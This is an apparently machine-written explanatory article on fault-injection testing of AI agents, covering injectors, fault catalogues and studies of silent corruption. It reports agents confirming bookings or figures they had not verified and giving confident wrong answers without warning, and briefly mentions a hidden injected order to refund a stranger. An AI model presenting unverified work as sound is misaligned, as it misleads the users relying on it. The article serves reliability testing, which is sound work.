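# Testing the reliability of AI agents by fault injection in development pipelines

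## What agents, faults and development pipelines are

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools and reading their results. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and change records in databases. Agents also depend on search services, booking systems, files and other programs, any of which can break. Fault injection means breaking one of these on purpose, at a chosen point, to see how the system responds. Engineers tested hardware and ordinary software this way for decades before anyone tested agents this way.

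A development pipeline is the series of automated steps that a software change goes through before it reaches users. A team that adds fault injection to its pipeline repeats the same faults after each change to the agent to learn whether the change has made the agent worse at handling them. Standard tests seldom show this. According to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), existing tool-use benchmarks measure success assuming that the tools respond correctly and on time.

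### The parts of an agent

An agent has four parts, and developers can change each of them separately. The model is the trained network that produces text. The prompt holds its standing instructions. The tools are functions it can request, such as a flight search. The harness is the software around the model: it supplies the prompt, runs the tools and manages what the model gets to read. The model cannot run anything itself. It writes a request in a fixed format, and the harness carries the request out and adds the result to the conversation. For this reason the AI company Anthropic, in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats a test of "an agent" as a test of model and harness together. (Anthropic also speaks of an "evaluation harness", which is separate software for running the tests.)

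*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a simulated airline with a written policy, a database of 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and thirteen tools, six of which can change the database. A second language model plays the customer. Suppose, for example, that the customer holds an economy ticket from New York to Seattle and asks to fly on 20 May instead, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m.

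The harness sends the model the policy, a description of the tools and the customer's message. The model requests the reservation record, and the harness fetches it. The policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets, but this ticket is in a different fare class and can be changed. The model then requests a search for direct flights on 20 May, which returns two, leaving at 1:00 and 6:00 in the morning, both too early. A search for one-stop flights finds a 19:00 departure through Atlanta for $255. The model describes it to the customer. Only after the customer agrees does the model request a call that writes to the database, replacing the old flights with the new ones. The tool returns the updated reservation, and the model tells the customer that the change is done.

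The trajectory is the ordered record of all this, and it differs from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

All four parts will change over time. The developers might switch to a newer model or reword the policy, and the team that owns the search tool might rename a field, without seeing any danger in it. Someone might also edit the harness to drop older messages to save space, which looks just as safe but removes the customer's 11 o'clock limit from the conversation before the search results arrive.

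### Continuous integration and what it takes for granted

Developers of ordinary software routinely use continuous integration to catch damage caused by code changes. They merge small changes into a shared copy of the program often, typically every day, and a server builds the program and runs automated tests on each change. Many of these tests form a regression suite, a fixed set that the server repeats to find regressions, which are losses of quality caused by a change. A gate is a rule that stops a change from being merged or released when its tests fail.

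For example, a function that calculates baggage fees might have a test that enters a gold member in economy with three bags and checks that the fee is zero. If a programmer's edit makes the function return any other number, the test fails and the pipeline blocks the edit. The programmer has changed only a few lines since the test last passed, so the error is easy to find.

Agent developers have adopted the routine and its vocabulary. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* describes building a coding agent in phases. In the first, developers rely on instinct and their own daily use of the agent. In the second, they add automated evaluations, partly to guard against regressions. Anthropic advises that a regression suite for an agent should pass nearly 100% of the time, so that any decline indicates that something is broken. But the routine rests on two assumptions that do not hold for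 agents.

One assumption is that the same input gives the same output. The baggage test returns the same verdict however often the server runs it, so a single failure is enough to show that a change is faulty. A language model, however, usually picks its words by random sampling. In the simulated airline of Yao and colleagues, the database functions are deterministic and the customer's instructions are fixed, yet the conversations still differ from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. A gate that required three straight passes would therefore block this agent more often than not, even if nobody had changed anything.

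Conventional software is not perfectly repeatable either. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr, 2004), which set much of the field's vocabulary, describes most faults left in large programs as "elusive" because they appear only under rare combinations of conditions. In conventional software, programmers can treat a test that gives inconsistent results as a problem to fix, but an agent's behavior normally varies from run to run.

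The other assumption is that a broken component produces an error message. A missing file raises an exception, and a dead server times out. Engineers deliberately build components that halt when something goes wrong instead of continuing with wrong values, a property that Avižienis and colleagues call fail-stop. Some of an agent's tools behave this way. In the simulated airline, a payment method that does not belong to the customer produces an explicit error, but the agent can enter the wrong number of chargeable bags without getting one, because the tool never checks that number against the policy.

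A language model can make faults harder to detect because it tolerates unexpected input. A conventional program that expects a number and receives a sentence will usually stop, but a language model can read either and continue. If the search tool returns last week's prices in the correct format, the format gives neither kind of program a reason to stop. Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure. When the agent then presents wrong work as sound, the result is silent corruption.

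### Fault, error and failure

The words "fault", "error" and "failure" mean much the same thing in everyday speech but have distinct meanings in dependability engineering, the study of how far people can justifiably trust computing systems. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the established or presumed cause of an error. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise, and most faults inside a system alternate between the two states.

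Faults, errors and failures form a chain, because one component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on that component. Suppose the flight search has a bug that turns 1:00 into 13:00. The bug lies dormant until somebody searches for that flight. Then the tool returns the wrong departure time, which is a failure of the tool and a fault for the agent. The wrong time is now an error in the conversation. The agent offers the customer a direct flight at 13:00 for $100, far cheaper than the trip through Atlanta. The customer accepts, and the agent rewrites the reservation. Every tool call has succeeded, but the customer holds a ticket for a plane that leaves at one in the morning.

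Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why an error may never become a failure. The first is redundancy, deliberate or accidental. If the reservation tool returns the true departure time after the change and the agent compares it with what it promised, the agent can still correct the mistake. The second is the system's behaviour, since it may never need the wrong value or may overwrite it in time. If the customer had asked to leave after 17:00, the agent would have ruled the flight out whether it took the departure time to be 13:00 or, correctly, 1:00.

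So an agent can get past a fault without noticing it, which makes any test result harder to interpret. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark that examines what fault-injection tests can prove, draws attention to what the agent could have known. Tool calls after the injected error may reveal the true value in time, reveal it only after the damage is done, or never reveal it. Two runs can therefore have the same fault and outcome even though only one gave the agent a fair chance to catch the error.

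The chain also explains why testers rarely need to recreate a real bug. If they change 1:00 to 13:00 in the tool's answer before it reaches the model, the agent faces the same situation the bug would have caused.

### From seeded errors to disabled servers

Putting defects into software on purpose began as a way of counting. In the 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding known errors to a program and seeing how many of them a tester found, much as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and catching a second sample. A US Air Force report of January 1977, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, works through an example. A program has 80 real errors, and someone secretly adds 20 more. A tester finds 25 errors, of which 6 are seeded. If seeded and real errors are equally easy to find, the estimated total is

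20 × 25 / 6 ≈ 83,

and subtracting the 20 seeded errors leaves 63 real ones, against a true figure of 80. The method is jumpy. Five seeded errors among the 25 would have given exactly 80, and four would have given 105. It also leans heavily on the assumption of equal difficulty, which, the report concedes, "may not reflect the facts of life in computerland".

Seeding measures how thorough the testing is. In the same decade, hardware engineers shorted connections on circuit boards to find out whether the machine itself would cope with faults. Software fault injection later tested the same thing in programs. *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira, 2016) describes it as deliberately injecting software faults to anticipate the worst that faulty software can do. It is particularly useful for testing fault-handling code, which rarely runs in normal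 operation. The quantity to measure there is what Avižienis and colleagues call coverage, the probability that a protective mechanism works given that the fault has occurred.

Engineers adopted fault injection for distributed systems, in which many computers cooperate over a network, because the worst breakdowns are hard to trigger just by running the system and waiting. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) attributes the method's standing to testers' ability to control faults and repeat them. For example, the network emulator NetEm can drop, delay, duplicate or corrupt real traffic on demand.

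In 2011, as Netflix moved to rented cloud servers, its engineers wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off servers at random during normal operating hours, while customers are using the service. Because servers were shut down regularly, every team had a strong reason to build services that could survive the loss. Later tools in the same family simulated the loss of one or more data centers, or of a whole cloud region. The wider practice of running such experiments, in production or close to it, became known as chaos engineering.

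Classical fault injection works at the boundaries of hardware, operating systems and programming interfaces, whereas the injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* alters the content, timing and format of what an agent's tools return. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In the procedure that *SSCBench* describes as typical, a tester chooses a task and an agent configuration, intervenes at one tool interaction, records the trajectory, and derives from it an outcome such as success or recovery.

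Faults can be injected into the model as well as into tool results. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) flipped two bits in a single randomly chosen weight, one of the numbers that make up the network, and left the tools and the rest of the software intact. The experiment's 6,814 runs covered 218 tasks, with 15 to 25 faulty runs and 8 to 13 fault-free runs per task. The fault-free runs are needed to distinguish the effect of the fault from chance variation between runs.

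### How fault injection differs from similar methods

Several other techniques also disturb a system to learn about it. They differ in what the tester alters and in what the tester wants to know.

| Method | What the tester alters | Question | Example with the flight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Something the system depends on | Does the system still reach the correct result? | The flight search returns 13:00 for a 1:00 departure |
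| Mutation testing | The program's own code, in small ways | Do the existing tests notice? | "More than three bags" becomes "three bags or more" in the fee function |
| Fuzzing | The input, with random or malformed data | Does the program crash or misbehave? | The customer's message is a string of random symbols |
| Load testing | The amount of work | At what volume does the system slow down or stop? | Ten thousand customers write at once |
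| Adversarial attack | Whatever an opponent can reach | Can someone turn the system to their own ends? | A flight description contains a hidden order to refund a stranger |

These categories overlap. Some writers count fuzzing as a form of fault injection, and a mutated search tool affects the agent as a faulty one would.

In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, an attack is a malicious fault that comes from outside the system, and the same software can often inject both attacks and accidental faults. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench that sits between an agent and its tools and changes the tools' responses, offers security faults alongside tool-execution and data-quality faults. But the results need to be interpreted differently. A service times out regardless of what the agent is doing, so it makes sense to measure how often the agent fails when that happens. An attacker looks for the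 moment and the wording that work, and keeps trying. An agent that handles 99 out of 100 stale prices correctly may be good enough for an airline, but one that resists 99 out of 100 malicious instructions is likely to fail if an attacker sends a few hundred. Reliability testing is therefore concerned with accidental faults.

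## How faults are injected into an agent's tools

An injector is a layer of software between an agent and its tools. Every tool call and every result passes through it. The injector uses the tool's name and arguments to determine whether to inject a fault. It then returns the tool's true result, an error or an altered result, and logs which one it returned.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* injects faults through a proxy called MCP-Injector. The proxy acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the real server, so neither has to change, and a single setting switches it off. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) uses a lighter design, a decorator, which is a short piece of code wrapped around the function that runs a tool. The decorator works with agents built on one framework, LangChain, whereas the proxy works with any agent that uses MCP.

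An injector can fake a refused call without contacting the real tool, but it normally lets a call go through before falsifying the result. The difference matters little for a flight search but a great deal for a tool that writes data, such as one that changes a reservation. The old reservation is still in place after a faked refusal, whereas after a falsified reply the database holds the new reservation and only the agent's information is wrong.

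### The injection algorithm

Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, sets out the decision in a few lines. In plain words:

```
when the agent calls a tool:
    draw a random number between 0 and 1
    use it to pick a fault from the profile, or no fault
    if there is no fault:
        run the tool and return its true result
    if the fault has the label "recoverable":
        return the fault's error message; do not run the tool
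    otherwise:
        run the tool, alter its result and return that
```

The profile lists faults and the share of each. At the "medium" setting, 17.5% of calls go wrong. Timeouts and rate limits each account for a quarter of these, truncated results for a fifth, and changed data formats and stale data for the rest.

A team that copies this algorithm should fix two weaknesses. First, the label "recoverable" determines both whether a retry can work and whether the agent sees an error, but some visible errors can't be fixed by retrying. For example, a suspended account produces an error that no retry will clear. Gupta labels it unrecoverable, so the algorithm would run the tool and alter the result when it ought to refuse the call. Second, the algorithm makes a new draw for each call and keeps no record of earlier faults, so even a supposedly permanent fault would usually be gone at the next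 call.

### A catalogue of faults

The examples in this table use the flight agent from the previous section.

| Fault | Example | Loud or quiet | Does a retry help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The flight search does not answer within a minute | Loud | Usually, if the outage is brief |
| Rate limit | The search refuses the agent's tenth request in a minute | Loud | After a wait, unless the provider has suspended the account |
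| Missing tool | The provider has withdrawn the baggage tool | Loud | No, the agent needs another route |
| Renamed parameter | The search now expects "departure_date" and rejects "date" | Loud | Only with the new name |
| Truncated result | The search returns two of nine flights | Quiet | Only if the cause has passed |
| Stale value | The search returns last week's fare | Quiet | Not until the stored copy updates |
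| Wrong value | A 1:00 departure appears as 13:00 | Quiet | Only if the cause has passed |
| Write without effect | The tool reports a changed booking, but the old flights remain | Quiet | Only if the cause has passed |

The last column rarely applies in practice to the quiet faults, because the agent gets no error that would make it try again. *SSCBench* includes a write without effect, which it creates by blocking one update to a reservation while keeping the tool's usual checks and success message. The agent will find the old flights if it reads the reservation afterwards, but if it relies on the message, it will tell the customer that the change is done.

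The name of a fault does not always show whether the fault is loud. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) uses "schema drift" for a tool that rejects a call with an unknown-argument error. In *AgentCheck*, the same term covers a renamed or missing field, which the agent may misread without seeing an error.

An injected delay must be shorter than the connection's time limit, or it will look the same as no reply at all. MCP-Injector delays replies by 30 seconds because the connection times out after 60. Iannillo tested both slow and missing replies in a small experiment with agents built on three OpenAI models. Iannillo ran each agent on five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill with a tip, three times with each of five faults, for 225 runs in all. All 45 runs with slow tools gave the right answer. When the tool never replied, 28 of 45 runs hit the experiment's own limit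 of 60 seconds.

The size of an alteration matters as much as its type. Iannillo falsified tool results at two strengths. When the tool returned obvious garbage, 7 of 45 runs ended with a wrong answer and no warning. When it returned something only slightly off, 24 did, according to the results table, though the paper's text gives 26. Kraishan changed numbers by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. MCP-Injector changes single characters in about 8% of words for a minor mistake and replaces about 35% of words for a wrong result. Its developers avoided higher settings because a fully scrambled reply tends to break the program that reads it, which makes the fault obvious. Two studies of "wrong values" may therefore be running very different tests.

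### How long a fault lasts

Experiments differ widely in how long faults last. Kraishan's faults occur once, after which the tool works normally, while Iannillo's last for the whole run. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), a retry succeeds half the time after a timeout or a locked database, but a missing file stays missing. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests loud and quiet faults, each in brief and permanent forms. This design is the most informative because an agent that simply repeats every failed call can cope with a brief loud fault but not a permanent one, and a test with only one of the two would miss the difference.

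Nobody knows what mix of faults agents meet in practice. The MCP-Injector paper draws a fault profile from public bug reports, found in 57,240 discussion threads from the repositories of 1,774 tool servers. GPT-4o sorted the failures by type and duration. In the resulting profile, 91.3% of faults are permanent. By type, 71.2% are explicit errors and 19.1% are wrong or malformed results without an error. But people seldom report a glitch that has gone by the time they look into it, so the paper treats the profile as a stress test. Its first author, Iannillo, had written in *ChaosLLM* that most production incidents are transient. A company's own incident log is probably a better guide than either paper.

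### When the injector acts

The simplest trigger is a fixed probability per call, as in Gupta's algorithm. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the same rule with probabilities of up to 0.5. Longer tasks then meet more faults. If each call fails with probability p, a task with n calls meets at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

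At Gupta's medium setting, the chance of meeting at least one fault is 32% for two calls and 62% for five. This can mislead a team comparing two versions of an agent. If a new prompt makes the agent double-check its bookings, the agent will make more calls, meet more faults and may score worse, even though it handles each fault as well as before.

A fixed seed makes the random numbers repeat, but the agent may still behave differently from run to run. If the injector takes its numbers from a single sequence, one extra call early in the run changes which number each later call gets. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators* avoids this by computing a separate seed for each step from the task, the trial, the step number and a few other settings. Even so, a fault scheduled for step 4 may hit a search in one run and a payment in the next.

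Alternatively, the tester can inject a single fault at a set step. Every run that reaches that step then receives exactly one fault, which makes runs easier to compare. Kraishan aimed for the middle of each task but set the step to half the number of user turns, and a turn often takes several tool calls. As a result, the median fault fired at step 3, while the reference solutions had a median of seven calls. *AgentCheck* specifies both the tool and the call, such as the first call to the flight search. It also records the tools' responses in a clean run and replays them in the faulted run as long as the agent makes the same calls. This removes variation in the tools' responses but not in the model's.

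Kaynar and colleagues' injector triggers a fault on the first call to a named tool whose arguments contain a given piece of text, such as a file name. The fault then affects the same piece of information in every run, no matter when the agent asks for it. Of the three triggers, this one is best suited to comparing two versions of an agent, because both face the same event. However, the agent may never make the call. For tasks in which several tools can do the same job, Zhu and colleagues address this problem by attaching the fault to whichever tool the agent calls first and leaving the others working normally. They also fix the false or failed response in advance, so every model receives the same one.

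### Faults that never fire

In Kraishan's study, timeout faults fired in 99% of trials and wrong-value faults in 97%, since almost any tool call could trigger them. The other two faults required a call to one particular tool. Missing-tool faults fired in 71% of trials and renamed-parameter faults in 74%, even though Kraishan had chosen the tools from the benchmark's reference solutions.

Some planned faults never fire, and others fire but change nothing. Kaynar and colleagues count 118 faulted runs out of 2,100 in which the agent never made the targeted call, so the fault never fired. Truncation fired in 307 runs, but 84 of them had nothing to cut, for instance because the true result had only one row.

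An agent can look robust because it never calls a faulty tool. In Iannillo's experiment, 15 of the 45 runs with an unresponsive tool ended correctly, and in all 15 the agent did the sum itself instead of calling the tool. OpenAI's o3 accounted for nine of these runs. It also had the best overall success rate, 78.7% against 64.0% for GPT-4, so part of its lead came from doing sums without the tool.

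Researchers disagree about what to do with runs in which the fault never fires. Kraishan excluded them, leaving 1,694 of 1,920 trials, whereas Kaynar and colleagues kept them. Keeping them dilutes the measured effect of the fault. In the MCP-Injector experiment, 12.2% of the runs under the fault profile received no fault, and the task-completion score fell by 60% with these runs included and by 67% without them. Excluding them creates a subtler problem, because the agent's own choices then determine which trials are counted. If a new prompt steers the agent away from the broken tool, the old and new versions no longer encounter the fault on the same tasks. It is safest to report results both ways, together with the firing rate for each version, since a change in that rate indicates that the agent now takes a different route.

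The injector is software too, and it needs tests of its own. Kraishan's self-test checks on every task that:

- clean runs contain no injected fault;
- each fault fires exactly once, at or after its target step;
- a wrong value differs from the true one but has the same type, and the environment's stored state stays intact;
- the same inputs produce the same fault again.

The MCP-Injector team added a control run in which the proxy passes every call through unchanged. Scores with and without the proxy did not differ significantly, and the proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call. Without this check, testers could mistake problems caused by the proxy itself for the effect of an injected fault.

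It is also worth comparing the faults that fired with the faults the tester asked for. Intermittent faults made up 8.0% of MCP-Injector's profile but only 6 of the 1,905 faults that fired. The developers had worked out their probabilities for a schedule that alternates between faulty and healthy phases, but the released program applies them to each single call. An intermittent explicit error has a 2.2% chance of firing on any call, and the injector drops it after about 4.3 calls on average, which gives

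0.022 × 4.3 ≈ 0.1

faults each time the injector selects it. In about nine cases out of ten the agent would notice nothing, because nothing had happened. The developers found this in their log of fired faults, and the test results alone would not have revealed it.

### Simulated and real tools

Many of these experiments run on simulated tools. Gupta's calendar, for example, is a small data structure in memory. Simulations are fast and inexpensive, and a tester can reset them exactly. Kaynar and colleagues object that simulations cannot reproduce real faults faithfully. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, gives the agent real files with real permissions, SQLite databases, a restricted command line and a local web server with prepared replies. The test program rebuilds all of this for every run.

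The benefit of this realism is unclear. Only three of the nine fault types come from real components: permission errors from the operating system, and network and login errors from the web server. The injector produces the other six by copying the error or result a real component would return, which a simulator could also do. Kaynar and colleagues don't report running the same tasks on simulated tools for comparison. However, real components give the agent ways to recover that a simulation's designer might not think to include. When the researchers let agents repair file permissions, the share of correct runs on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9% for one model, DeepSeek-V4, but barely changed for the weakest model.

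The MCP-Injector experiment used 25 existing tool servers, some of which draw on live services. This is closer to production, but live services have their own faults and change from day to day, so a test that failed on Monday may pass on Tuesday for reasons unrelated to the agent. Recording and replaying responses, as AgentCheck does, avoids much of this variation. Making the recording still requires one run with real effects, so AgentCheck's developers recommend using servers that are read-only or isolated from anything important.

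### Faults inside and between agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents, for example a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, and an injector can interfere with their messages as well as their tools. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject a fault when an agent calls the model, calls a tool, sends a message or receives one. It marks each injected fault in the trajectory where it occurred, so that nobody later mistakes it for a real one. *When Messages Go Wrong* describes another injector, AgentChaos, which alters the model's replies.

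Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, compiled the broadest list, with 15 types of fault in seven groups.

| Group | Faults | How the injector causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Impossible steps; a missing constraint | A language model rewrites the plan |
| Memory | Deleted messages; an over-compressed history | A program cuts the history |
| Reasoning | A false statement in place of a fact | A language model rewrites the output |
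| Action | Wrong tool; wrong argument; malformed argument | A language model makes the first two changes, a program the third |
| Configuration | Conflicting roles; an order to trust another agent blindly | The injector edits the agent's standing instructions |
| Instruction | Contradictory demands; vague demands | A language model rewrites the user's request |
| Communication | A message returned to its sender; one message sent many times; a message sent to the wrong agents | A program reroutes or copies messages |

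About half of these faults need a language model to write them, in this case GPT-5-mini. That makes them plausible but harder to repeat, since the model may write a different fault each time. A team that wants to use them in a regression suite should generate each one once and save the text.

Jia and colleagues tested three systems and measured robustness as the share of tasks a system solved without faults that it still solved with them. MetaGPT, which writes code in a fixed sequence of roles, kept only 43.84% of its solved tasks on the model DeepSeek-V3 when its plans contained impossible steps. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and sends doubtful answers back for correction, kept more than 89% under planning faults. The researchers credit the correction loop. They may well be right, but the two systems did different tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of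 the design from that of the task. Each task was also run only once per condition, so a task solved by luck without faults lowers the robustness score if the system then fails it with faults, even if the fault did not cause the failure. This matters most for the third system, Camel, which solved at most 37.8% of its shopping tasks even without faults.

One comparison avoids the first problem because it changes only the model and keeps the system and tasks the same. The injector instructed Table-Critic's judge to accept answers without checking them, then inserted errors into the answers. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still solved 70.61% of the tasks it had solved without the faults. With GPT-5, the stronger model, it solved only 6.32% of them, because GPT-5 followed the bad instruction more faithfully. In a development pipeline, this fault would be a careless edit to a prompt, and the result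 suggests that a stronger model can make such an edit more damaging.

### The reliability surface

ReliabilityBench combines faults with repeated runs and reworded requests. Gupta defines a "reliability surface" R(k, ε, λ) as the probability, averaged over tasks, that k runs of a task all succeed at wording level ε and fault level λ. At ε = 0, the agent receives the original request. At ε = 0.1, the request is reworded with synonyms or a different date format, and at ε = 0.2, it may also contain irrelevant details or a correction partway through. For example, R(2, 0.1, 0.2) is the probability of two successes in a row with light rewording and medium faults.

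The idea is useful because agents face real users and outages at the same time, and an agent that copes with each separately may not cope with both. Gupta's measurements, however, cover Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so they are now mainly useful as an example of the method.

The test had 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program judged each run by the final state of the simulated system, for example whether the right passenger held a confirmed reservation. Gupta compared two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures. Running every task at three wording levels and two fault levels, with both designs and two runs per setting, gave 480 episodes per model. Another 320 episodes tested types of fault separately, bringing the total to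 1,280.

For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the surface falls from 96.88% with the original wording and no faults to 84.0% with both rewording and faults. Faults alone lower ReAct's score by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10.0. But the surface has only six points, from three wording levels and two fault levels, and no values for k above 2.

Gupta also ranks the types of fault and concludes that rate limits do the most harm. Out of 80 runs in each condition, the agents passed 79 with timeouts only, 78 with truncated results only, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits only. The ranking therefore rests on a few failures. If six failures fell at random on two groups of 80 runs, a split at least as uneven as the five to one between rate limits and timeouts would occur about 21% of the time. Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the 80 runs as independent when they are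 20 tasks run four times each. A single task that goes badly with rate limits could account for most of the gap. Gupta suggests that the mixture did better than rate limits alone because variety may help agents adapt. A simpler explanation is that the mixture included the easier faults, since its pass rate of 96.25% is close to the 96.7% average of the three separate rates.

The paper's own figures do not support its claim that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20 to 40%. Without injected faults, the largest gap between ReAct's rate of succeeding once and its rate of succeeding twice in a row is in travel and shopping, where 87.5% falls to 75.0%, a drop of 12.5 points and an overstatement of 17%. The gap is 8.4 points in support, and there is none in scheduling. Across the entire surface, with both rewording and faults, the fall is 12.9 points. The figures for travel and shopping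 also do not fit the design the paper describes. Five tasks, three wording levels and two runs make 30 episodes per model, and no whole number of successes out of 30, or out of 60 for both models, comes to 87.5%. More runs in a row would widen the gap, and harsher faults might too, but Gupta tested neither. The paper's advice to expect 70 to 80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark is therefore a guess.

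## Silent corruption and how often it happens

Silent corruption is a failure in which an agent's answer or stored data is wrong, but the agent presents its work as sound and the person relying on it gets no warning. The term covers both invented figures and correct sums of incomplete data, because the user gets a wrong number either way. It can also happen without a fault, since an agent can damage a document while all its tools are working.

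A single fault can have several outcomes. The table uses as its example the flight search from the earlier sections, which shows a 1:00 departure as 13:00.

| Outcome | What happens | Is the result right? | Does the customer get a warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The agent reads the new reservation, finds the 1:00 departure and rebooks the customer through Atlanta | Yes | Not needed |
| Lucky success | The direct flight sells out before the agent can book it, so the agent books the trip through Atlanta | Yes | Not needed |
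| Honest failure | The agent reports that it cannot confirm the departure time and changes nothing | No | Yes |
| Visible crash | The harness stops with an error before the agent answers | No | Yes |
| Silent corruption | The agent books the 1:00 flight and confirms a 13:00 departure | No | No |

The customer can still phone the airline after an honest failure or a crash, but doesn't learn of silent corruption until reaching the airport. A lucky success harms nobody, but it misleads the tester because the run passes with a correct booking, even though the agent accepted the false time and may act on it in the next run.

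Researchers use separate terms for the fault and for the agent's response to it. Kraishan calls the quiet fault itself "silent corruption". Kaynar and colleagues call a wrong answer asserted as fact a "fabrication", even if the agent calculated it faithfully from incomplete data. Adoption means using an injected false value as if it were true. It concerns only that value, so an agent that adopts it may still warn the user or reach the right result by luck.

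### Two hard cases

Sometimes an agent doubts a value and uses it anyway. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a search engine, a second model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code, then falsified what these tools returned. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, expose their full reasoning. When they gave a falsified calculation as their answer, their reasoning mentioned some conflict in 88% and 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. A few of the mentions may have been about rounding or formatting, which were also counted as conflicts. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search results or calculations carried a warning. The figure was 1.5% without Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned users unusually often.

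A run counts as silent corruption if the agent gives a wrong answer and mentions its doubts only in its reasoning, because the person who relies on the answer doesn't see them. If the answer itself includes a clear warning, the run is still a failure but not a silent one. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports an experiment in which the harness warned agents that a number had failed a check. The agents' stated confidence averaged 0.43 after such a warning, compared with 1.00 in clean runs, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Counting every wrong answer in this experiment as silent corruption would therefore overstate how often it happened. Stored data needs a stricter standard, because if an agent writes a doubtful number into a database and mentions its doubt only in the chat, the next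 person to open the record won't see that doubt.

In the other hard case, nothing the agent has seen contradicts the false value. Dip and colleagues sent slightly mistaken queries, such as ones with a misnamed filter, to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned a normal-looking but wrong result for at least one mistake, in one case a count 691 times too large. The researchers then built a catalog of 400 records that is designed to make the same kind of error and returns only a count. Suppose 120 of the records describe human samples, and 30 of those samples are frozen. When the agent asks for frozen human samples, the catalog ignores the word "frozen" and returns 120, which is a plausible count.

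This is still silent corruption, since the user receives a false number without a warning. Whether the agent could have prevented it depends on what other queries it could have made. In this case, it could have requested the human samples that are *not* frozen. A catalog that ignores the condition would return 120 again, and the two groups cannot total 240 if there are only 120 human samples in all. If no such query exists, the test measures the tool much more than the agent. A team should still count those failures because they harm its users, but it should not expect a better prompt to fix them.

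### How often agents notice

Kraishan tested six models, one reasoning model and one "instruct" model from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before acting, while instruct models respond directly. Kraishan measured whether the agent noticed a problem separately from how its task turned out. In each of the 1,920 trials, a separate language model read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Nothing it read revealed whether Kraishan had injected a fault.

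| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% |

Scores for the three kinds of explicit error were within half a point of each other, although these errors require different responses. This suggests that the agents were reacting to the error message itself.

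The last row of the table changes how the middle one should be read. Agents complained about more than a quarter of correct results, so some of the 58.8% are probably complaints they would have made anyway. If unfounded complaints are equally common when the value is wrong, the agents noticed the wrong value itself in about

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 44%

of trials. The same correction gives 88% for explicit errors, so the gap between loud and quiet faults becomes wider. The estimate for wrong values is also rough. All the trials come from only 24 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval around the 58.8% runs from 45.7% to 71.2%.

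The remaining 41% of trials did not necessarily end in silent corruption. Kraishan compared the final state of each simulated environment with its state after a fault-free run of the same task by the same model. After a wrong value, the two states matched in 60.4% of trials, almost as often as the states after two fault-free runs (63.3%). Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. Kraishan's explanation is that a false value the agent only reads changes its report but not the environment. The user may then get a wrong figure even though the stored data is correct. The experiment did not score the figures in the agents' reports, so although it shows that agents often miss quiet faults, it did not measure how often users are misled.

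### How often agents give a wrong answer

Kaynar and colleagues did check the answers. Their four agents worked on 30 tasks. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known truth and sorted the 2,100 faulted runs into "correct", "fabricated" and "honest failure". The last group includes runs in which the agent gave no answer, so its label is generous. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

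| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Share of failures that were fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ little in the first column, but about half of Haiku's failures were confident wrong answers, compared with about one in six of DeepSeek's. Haiku also fabricated slightly more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which completed half as many tasks.

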